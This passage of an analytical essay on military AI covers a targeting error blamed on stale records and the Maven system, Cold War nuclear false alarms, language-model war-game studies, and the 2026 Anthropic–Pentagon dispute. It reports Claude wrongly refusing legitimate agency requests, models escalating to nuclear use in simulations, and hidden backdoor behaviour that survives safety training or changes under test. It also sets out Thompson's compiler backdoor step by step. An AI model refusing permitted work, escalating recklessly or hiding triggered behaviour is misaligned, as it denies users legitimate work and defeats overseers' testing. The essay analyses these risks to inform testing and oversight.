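The evidence for misplaced trust is nevertheless thinner than for the other two explanations. It comes from officials describing what some of their colleagues expected, and it is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which senior commanders knew about the warnings and went ahead. A missing alert in Maven cannot explain their decision if they already knew about the warnings. It could explain why their staff did not object, especially if the warnings were visible in the databases but not in Maven, but the published accounts leave this unclear.

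There was too little time to review the targets. If each of 1,000 targets needed two hours of review, the work would take 2,000 hours, or four days for 50 reviewers working ten hours a day. At the same pace, Central Command's original civilian-protection team of ten would have needed 20 days, and its one remaining member would have needed 200.

These are not the hours anyone spent, because planners did not have to start from nothing. The military had prepared some of the targets before the war, and its file on Minab was years old. But an old file saves time only if nobody checks it again. As a headquarters relies more on peacetime work, its accuracy in war depends more on whether anyone kept that work up to date.

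The officials blamed the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Xinhua's summary adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly. There was a military argument for haste, since the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a launcher left alone on the first day might fire on the second. That is a good reason to hit launchers at once, but a much weaker one for hitting an unverified building that had stood in the same place for over a decade, at the edge of a base that other weapons were hitting anyway.

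A quicker check might have been enough. If 400 of the 1,000 targets were fixed sites with old records, and an analyst could compare each record with a recent image in 15 minutes, ten analysts could have checked them all in ten hours. Hurried analysts will miss some changes, but children's play markings and a wall across the compound are among the easier ones to spot. Commanders could also have postponed strikes on any of these sites that the analysts had not checked.

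Lack of time therefore explains why nobody corrected the record in February, but not why it was still wrong after nearly ten years. Most likely, a long-standing error in the records became deadly when commanders chose a pace that left no time to check them and then waived the rule requiring a check. Misplaced trust in Maven probably made this easier, but nobody has yet shown that the strike would not have happened without it.

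### Testing the people and databases along with the software

Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate AI before deploying it has not kept up with the number of models it buys. They are mostly concerned with language models, which change constantly and can sound convincing when they are wrong. Testing the model alone would have been of little use in the Minab case. Maven could have passed easily if testers had given it accurate records and scored its rankings, and it could also have passed if they had given it the false record and checked only whether it ranked a Guards facility sensibly.

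A useful test would have followed target files through the whole process, up to the point of launch. Testers could take 1,000 real files and include 50 sites whose use has changed, such as a barracks that is now a clinic. For each one, the truth should be available somewhere, in a recent image or an analyst's note, as it was for Minab. The ordinary staff would then prepare a strike list, without knowing which files were planted, and the testers would count how many of the 50 were on it. They would need to examine several things along the way:

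- **Connections between systems.** Does a note in one database reach the people who use another?
- **Warnings.** Does a flag on an old record remain visible inside Maven, and can an officer dismiss hundreds of flags at once?
- **Users' beliefs.** What do the staff think Maven checks, and does the contract agree?
- **Pace and staffing.** How many planted errors get through at 100 targets a day, and how many at 1,000, with only the staff who would be on duty in a war?
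- **Sound targets.** How many does the process reject by mistake?

Fifty planted files would be enough to expose a serious weakness but not to show that the process is very reliable. By the 3/n rule, testers would need to plant about 300 errors, and all of them would have to be caught, to be confident that fewer than one in 100 gets through. Comparing results at different paces might be more useful than measuring the overall rate. If two of the 50 errors reached the list at 100 targets a day and 20 did at 1,000, a commander with these results would know roughly how many more errors to expect from a faster campaign before ordering one.

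The result would apply only to the process as tested. Cutting the civilian-protection team from ten people to one changes that process at least as much as a new version of the software does, and should require another test, as should a new language model. Retesting for each new model would be demanding under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release. But an exercise on paper uses no aircraft or missiles, so the testers could probably repeat it fairly often.

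Senior commanders would have to take part because, by CNN's account, they set the warnings aside. An exercise cannot fully reproduce the pressure from Washington on the eve of a war, so the results would probably look better than reality.

Engineers could also make the warning harder to ignore. A program can easily check the age of a record, though nobody can write a formula for "never target a civilian". It could keep any fixed site off the strike list until an analyst has compared the site with an image from, for example, the past 30 days. Commanders would want a way to override the rule in an emergency, and they apparently had one in February. The program could make them override it one target at a time, with a recent picture of the site on the screen, and write down their reason for going ahead.

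## Nuclear warning: false alarms, human doubt and language models in simulated crises

At Minab, people relied on a record they had reason to doubt. During the Cold War, by contrast, officers watching for nuclear attack several times refused to believe computer warnings of missiles that did not exist. In two of the three best-documented false alarms, people rejected the warning mainly by checking it against other machines. The three cases therefore support a narrower claim than the one many writers have made, that human judgement prevented a nuclear war.

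### How the American warning system worked

American satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then tracked the missile. The same disturbance is unlikely to fool both, because they detect different physical effects. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine much less.

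The main computers belonged to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its assessments to the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to two Pentagon command posts. The satellites and the radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all these posts, so an officer in Nebraska or Washington could compare NORAD's conclusion with the sensor data.

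When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, senior commanders joined a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but as of October 1980, nobody had called one.

### November 1979: a test shown as an attack

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed an all-out Soviet attack. As part of a test, NORAD's computers were running software that simulated such an attack, and its output passed onto the live displays and from there to the other command posts. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the simulated attack had the unmistakable pattern of a strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, so nobody could have dismissed it from the displays alone.

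*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official account. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

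Other accounts disagree on whether NORAD believed the warning. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought it was very probably false. But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Brown was defending his department's system and the NORAD officers were answering a critical senator, so both had reasons to make the episode sound better controlled than it was.

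The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the false alarm, and that NORAD could not reproduce the error exactly. This corrects the popular story that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials had refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

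### June 1980: a failed chip

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews nevertheless went to their aircraft and started the engines. The command's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

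Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the posts reached this conclusion because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. Nobody at NORAD could see this because its command post had no display of what its computers were sending to other command posts. Any chip can fail, but the designers had chosen a test format in which one wrong digit could turn a routine message into an attack warning.

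On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the line test and added a display of outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command also told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

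Some military preparations went ahead even though officers did not believe the first alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Under the procedures, calling the conference required an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

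The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. He wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The episode is usually dated to November 1979, but it may have happened in June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., Odom wrote that he had monitored that night's conference call, and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily have produced the number 2,200.

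Whichever night it was, Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. According to Brown, officers in November had needed up to six minutes to determine whether the attack was real.

### September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more.

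In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a very low angle, which its designers had chosen to keep out reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, so this was at most their second equinox in service. The following year, it apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

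Petrov had less evidence than the Americans. Soviet radars could detect a missile only about 15 minutes before it landed, and the satellites were supposed to double that warning time. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* mentions that the radars showed nothing unusual, but they would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. Petrov also distrusted the new satellites. He doubted the alarm mainly because he expected the United States to start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. This was sensible, but it relied on a guess about American plans, and a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders might have looked much the same.

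Accounts differ about what he did next. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while others say he called the next command centre to insist that the alarm was false. He was later investigated, and believed the investigators wanted to blame him for flaws in equipment that had been rushed into service.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. The computer probably sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, not to launch on a warning alone. The General Staff might have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, which would have been alarming in itself during a tense autumn. But nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov, who was responsible for checking the warning, had confirmed it.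 He did not know either, which is why he deserves credit for his decision.

### Whether human judgement saved the day

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Petrov may be an example, but the American officers of 1979 and 1980 were following procedure when they compared sources. Brown praised their judgement but also credited the separate paths by which sensor data reached them.

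Independent sensors can make simultaneous false alarms very rare. If satellites and radars each report a false attack once a year, and each false report lasts ten minutes, the two will overlap about once in 26,000 years, provided their errors are independent. A fault that affects both displays removes this protection. The test scenario of 1979 entered the system after the sensors, so it could imitate an attack on NORAD's screen however many sensors there were. Officers elsewhere could see the sensors' own data, which exposed the false alarm.

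The record of correct dismissals is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held over 18 months:

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

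(GAO lists the repeat alarm of 6 June as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says that officers contained it at a lower level.)

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have had a perfect record. The record therefore cannot show whether officers would have recognised a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with one that arrived in the middle of stray data.

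The record is also too short to show that a wrongful launch was very unlikely. By the 3/n rule, 147 correct dismissals are compatible with a 2 per cent chance of error each time, or about two errors a year at that rate of alarms. For the four cases serious enough to reach a threat assessment conference, the upper bound on the chance of error is 53 per cent. These figures are not estimates of the risk of war, because the president would also have had to believe the false warning before anyone launched a missile.

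The known cases are also a biased sample, because if an officer's mistake had started a nuclear war, few historians would have survived to study it. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, says that the list of close calls will remain incomplete because governments keep the data secret. This secrecy probably hides some cases in which people made matters worse.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the country close to unleashing nuclear war, but in 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since starting a bomber's engines is a much smaller step than sending it to attack. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the circumstances were lucky, and that commanders might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if the two countries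 had been in a crisis.

### An American "dead hand"

Some strategists think there will soon be too little time for this kind of checking. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI are shrinking the time the United States would have to detect a launch, choose a response and transmit the order. They proposed an automated system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this as giving AI control over the launch button.

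The name comes from a Soviet system, also called Perimeter, built in the 1980s to retaliate if an American strike killed the leadership. If its commanders lost contact with the leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit orders to the missiles. The National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic because it still needed those officers.

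The case for such a system is that an enemy could no longer hope to escape retaliation by striking before the president can act. It might also make leaders more patient, because a president who is sure his forces will retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter also had the advantage of waiting for explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a flash of sunlight.

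O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the idea should remain a dead issue. Missile submarines are a good reason to agree, because an enemy can't easily find them at sea and they can retaliate hours or days after an attack. The United States therefore has to preserve someone with the authority to order retaliation and a way to transmit the order, which doesn't require a machine to decide within minutes.

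A machine that responded to warnings would have to handle false ones too. Suppose the machine halves the yearly chance of a surprise attack, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Suppose also that it has to judge 98 possible threats a year, the rate in 1979 and 1980, and that each mistake starts a war. To do more good than harm, it must be wrong less than once in about 196,000 judgements. Testers would need about 590,000 faultless judgements to show this, which is 6,000 years' worth of alarms. They could simulate alarms much faster, but only by imagining what might go wrong, as with missile-defence software.

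A machine would not necessarily have failed in the cases already described. In 1979, a program connected directly to the satellites and radars could have applied the two-sensor rule within seconds, and more reliably than a tired officer. This is a good use for a program as long as its job is to expose false alarms. If it can also launch missiles, its programmers need to have foreseen every place where false data might enter, including the test equipment.

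### Language models in simulated crises

A language model, a large neural network trained on text, can produce advice about any crisis someone describes to it, while a fixed set of responses covers only the crises its designers imagined. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of invented countries to see how the models behave.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model each run a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The team tried five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in a neutral setting, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even in the neutral setting. Nuclear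 attacks were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers.

That experiment had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams facing the same choices. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models were sometimes more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. The simulated discussions also contained little real disagreement, which is a serious defect in an adviser because a useful discussion of a false alarm needs someone to object.

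Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

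At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Most of this use was limited, and attacks on the scale of a full nuclear war were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never gave in. If the games were independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 76 to nearly 100 per cent. But the same three models played all the games, so the results are less informative than 21 independent trials would be.

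The variation within each model matters more for anyone who might rely on one. In a game about fear of a first strike, Claude identified that both sides were caught in a spiral and de-escalated. In a different scenario, against a copy of itself, it moved to an expanded nuclear campaign by the fifth turn. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and usually lost ground as a result, but it became much more aggressive when the game had a stated deadline. It would have seemed cautious to testers who used only open-ended games, but a real crisis is likely to have deadlines.

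Payne found that the side more willing to escalate gained an advantage, and concluded that this "validates Kahn's central insight". Herman Kahn was a Cold War strategist who called this advantage "escalation dominance". The games are poor evidence for Payne's conclusion. The rules determined what counted as winning, so the result shows mainly that those rules favoured players willing to escalate. The models had also presumably been trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, including Kahn's. And Payne's conclusion depends on escalation remaining controlled, which a leader in a real crisis cannot count on.

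The usual objection to all these experiments is that a model may respond to a simulated crisis as a game. Nobody dies, the instructions describe a contest, and much of the model's training text is about players who try to win. People take risks in games too, so Lamparth's comparison with humans is useful. The objection is still a good reason not to read the 95 per cent as a forecast of what a model would recommend in a war.

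A language model might not be able to tell a real crisis from a simulated one, because both would reach it as text. It could then advise on an attack as if it were an exercise, the opposite of the mistake in November 1979, when a computer presented an exercise as an attack. Researchers could test this by giving models identical crises, labelled as a drill in half the runs and as real in the others, and comparing how often they escalate. They could also include contradictory sensor reports and count how often the models ask for more evidence before making a recommendation.

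### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress declared in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action, but this provision is a statement of policy and contains no penalty.

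In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president still makes that decision when he acts on a machine's assessment of an attack and picks from options that a language model wrote. The 2022 review also covered the actions that inform the president, but it did not specify how much a person must do, so automation bias could still turn an officer's review of a warning into a formality.

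Outsiders cannot yet check any of this. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors counted warheads under past treaties, but satellites cannot photograph software. A government could show inspectors one version and install another after they left. It would also be reluctant to show them the real one, because an enemy who knew how a warning system classified launches could look for ways to deceive it. Inspectors might confirm that an officer has to turn a key without learning whether he would ever have grounds to refuse. Decades after the Soviet Union built Perimeter, historians still depend on the Russian authorities to declassify records of its development.

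Hart and Goldwater had far better access. Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre, committee staff questioned officials, and the two senators reported within four months of the request. No foreign government could expect that much access, but nuclear powers could exchange similar reports on what the machines got wrong, who disbelieved them and on what evidence.

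## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a military can trust those who train its AI

A government cannot inspect its rivals' warning software, and it may not understand its own much better if a private company made it. In 2026 the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought over this problem in two courts. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own. The department feared that Anthropic's training might make Claude refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Both arguments concern how far a commander can depend on the people who set a machine's behaviour months earlier.

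### From a contract to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, since March 2025. The policy for Claude Gov allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At the time, the Pentagon saw no security risk in these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

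That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put such a clause into every AI contract.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about how the military should use AI than about who should decide. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". His statement does not bind the department later, and in May its under secretary Emil Michael told senators that Golden Dome had an autonomous element.

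On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

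Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors the same day to end all business with the company. The campaign against Iran began a day later, and Central Command used Claude in it through Maven.

Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who was negotiating for the department, wrote to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage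 how the department obtained AI during a war.

### Two arguments about reliability

Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He said that Anthropic based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and that it was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. A supplier's knowledge of how its product fails is a good reason to listen to it. Staff at Central Command apparently expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not, and a clear statement of what the software could not do might have corrected them.

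But reliability explains only part of Anthropic's position. That argument would no longer hold once a model made fewer mistakes than officers do. It also doesn't apply well to mass surveillance, which a more reliable model would make easier. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it relied more on the claim that existing law does not anticipate what AI can do. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. A general could reasonably accept an engineer's judgement about a machine's abilities and still think that elected officials should decide what the country ought not to do.

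The department could have tested the claim about reliability. Under the 3/n rule, testers would need about 3,000 cases without an error to show that Claude picks a wrong target in fewer than one case in 1,000. To finish within the department's 30-day goal for adopting new models, they would have to run about 100 cases a day.

The department's argument changed during the lawsuits. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a delivered model does not change and that the company cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The department then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version before delivering it. Anthropic described this as a fear of secret limits that the department's "testing might not catch", as quoted in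 Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

Two incidents supported the fear. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

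Accounts of that conversation differ. In the D.C. case, the government presented evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record did not show what the executive's concern was. It also found that Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object.

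The first incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate work, though neither incident is evidence of sabotage. A model trained to refuse forbidden tasks will sometimes mistake a permitted task for a forbidden one. Suppose Claude helps the crew of the invented missile battery by comparing tracks with flight schedules, and wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, mistaking it for autonomous killing. If the crew made 5,000 requests a month, it would get five wrongful refusals, and one might come during an attack. The department's concern is therefore reasonable, though it applies to any model that a company has trained to refuse certain tasks.

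### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. A majority of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department on 25 September. The rulings differ partly because the laws do:

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
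| Why the department acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the department, 2 to 1 |

Lin held that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the department had ignored its own procedures. Its rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that claim hard to reconcile with the government's continuing talks with the company about Mythos, a newer model. Her ruling left the department free to buy from another company.

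In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it in a way that disrupts its function.
2. To manipulate something can simply mean to arrange, operate or control it.
3. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, so it manipulates what Claude does.
4. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system that relied on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed.

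Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter a delivered model, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

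This reasoning is sound as engineering. The people who train a model influence every later use of it, just as Patriot's programmers influenced the decision to fire on the Tornado when they wrote the criteria for an enemy missile. But the same is true of every supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wonders whether the government could next designate a transport company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

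The majority did point to something more specific, describing Anthropic as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The California order says that the limits on military use are purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. Both could be right if the California finding refers only to models that Anthropic has already delivered. It is unclear whether the company had trained Claude Gov to refuse either of the disputed uses.

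Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the Act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Her view also makes more sense as a way to manage risk. A buyer can test for a refusal that the supplier has disclosed. A company that trained its model to refuse the same things without telling the buyer would be more dangerous, and this designation gives suppliers a reason not to disclose refusals. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for commanders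 if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is true, but, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges, the department could have removed the uncertainty by not buying Claude.

The department's best answer is that Claude could still reach its systems inside other companies' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules also cover subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why those rules were inadequate.

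The appeals court's decision let the department continue removing Claude, a process it began in the spring. According to Mondaq, the department's deadline for ending all activities that involve Anthropic was 30 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department had still not posted the formal order it needs to impose the ban broadly on contractors.

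Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

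### Thompson's compiler

Computer scientists knew the underlying problem long before language models. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the code people write (the source code) into instructions a computer can run. A dishonest programmer could proceed like this:

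1. He changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of his own.
2. He makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both changes again.
3. He runs the altered source code through the compiler once, keeps the result, and then deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the password program and the compiler now shows nothing wrong, but every new compiler made with the old one inherits the trick. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

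In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a partial defence, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. A tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, translates the same code again with the result, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Under the right conditions, an honest compiler will match exactly. The tester still has to trust something, but an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way to escape detection.

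Nobody can check a language model this way. A compiler's source code determines the correct translation, so an inspector has something to compare the result against. A model's closest equivalent is its training data and the program that trained it, but two training runs can produce different values for the numbers that make up the model, even if nobody has tampered with either run. An inspector also cannot predict what the model will do by reading those billions of numbers.

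Experiments have shown that hidden behaviour in a language model can survive training meant to make the model safe. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Random tests would probably miss a trigger that occurs in one request in a million, just as they could miss a missile shield's rare weak points.

The department's fear of secret limits was not absurd. But its other suppliers could also hide something, as could one of their employees or a hacker. A public disagreement is weak evidence that a company plans to sabotage its customer, since a company with such a plan would have good reason to avoid a quarrel. Lin found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage the department.

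### When AI writes the code

Contractors also sell the government products that they built with Claude's help. A ban on Claude will disable any features that call the model while a program runs, but code that Claude has already written will stay in place and work as before.

This makes AI-written code easier to check than an AI that makes decisions during an operation. People can read the finished program, test it and prove properties of it, regardless of what wrote it. The proof of seL4 would be just as good if a language model had written the kernel. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition could judge Vibecheck's answers without trusting Claude Code, which wrote much of Vibecheck. A commander who wants help from a language model could therefore ask it to draft the battery's rule for silent aircraft, and have people check the draft for faults well before any attack. That is much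 safer than asking the model what to do about each aircraft as it approaches.

The main difficulty is the volume of code to review. At a careful 200 lines an hour, one person could read seL4's 8,700 lines in about 44 hours. The 100,000 lines of changes to the X-62A's software would take 500 hours. If a model wrote that much every week, 13 people would have to read full time to keep up. If a headquarters assigned only two, they would have to rush their approvals, as officers do when they confirm targets in 20 seconds.

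If a tester doubts a rule in the battery's software, the programmers can usually explain why they wrote it that way. If a model wrote the rule and nobody studied it, there may be nobody who can explain it. The department should therefore make a named engineer responsible for understanding each critical part of the software, including those a model wrote.

Tests also need a separate author. If a model writes both the program and its tests, and misreads a limit of 100 metres a second as 100 knots, about half the speed, the tests will probably contain the same mistake and the program will pass. People who have not seen the code could write the tests from the specification. A second model would help less if it tends to misread the same sentences.

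A coding model resembles Thompson's compiler, because a flaw in it could spread to everything it writes. But the model writes source code, where a careful reader might find the flaw. That protection largely disappears if the only reader is another copy of the same model.

### What a buyer can do

The department already tests each new Claude model before approving it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and the companies that host the model give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. They are well suited to finding ordinary refusals, since ordinary requests produce them. The department did not explain in its record why its tests would be insufficient.

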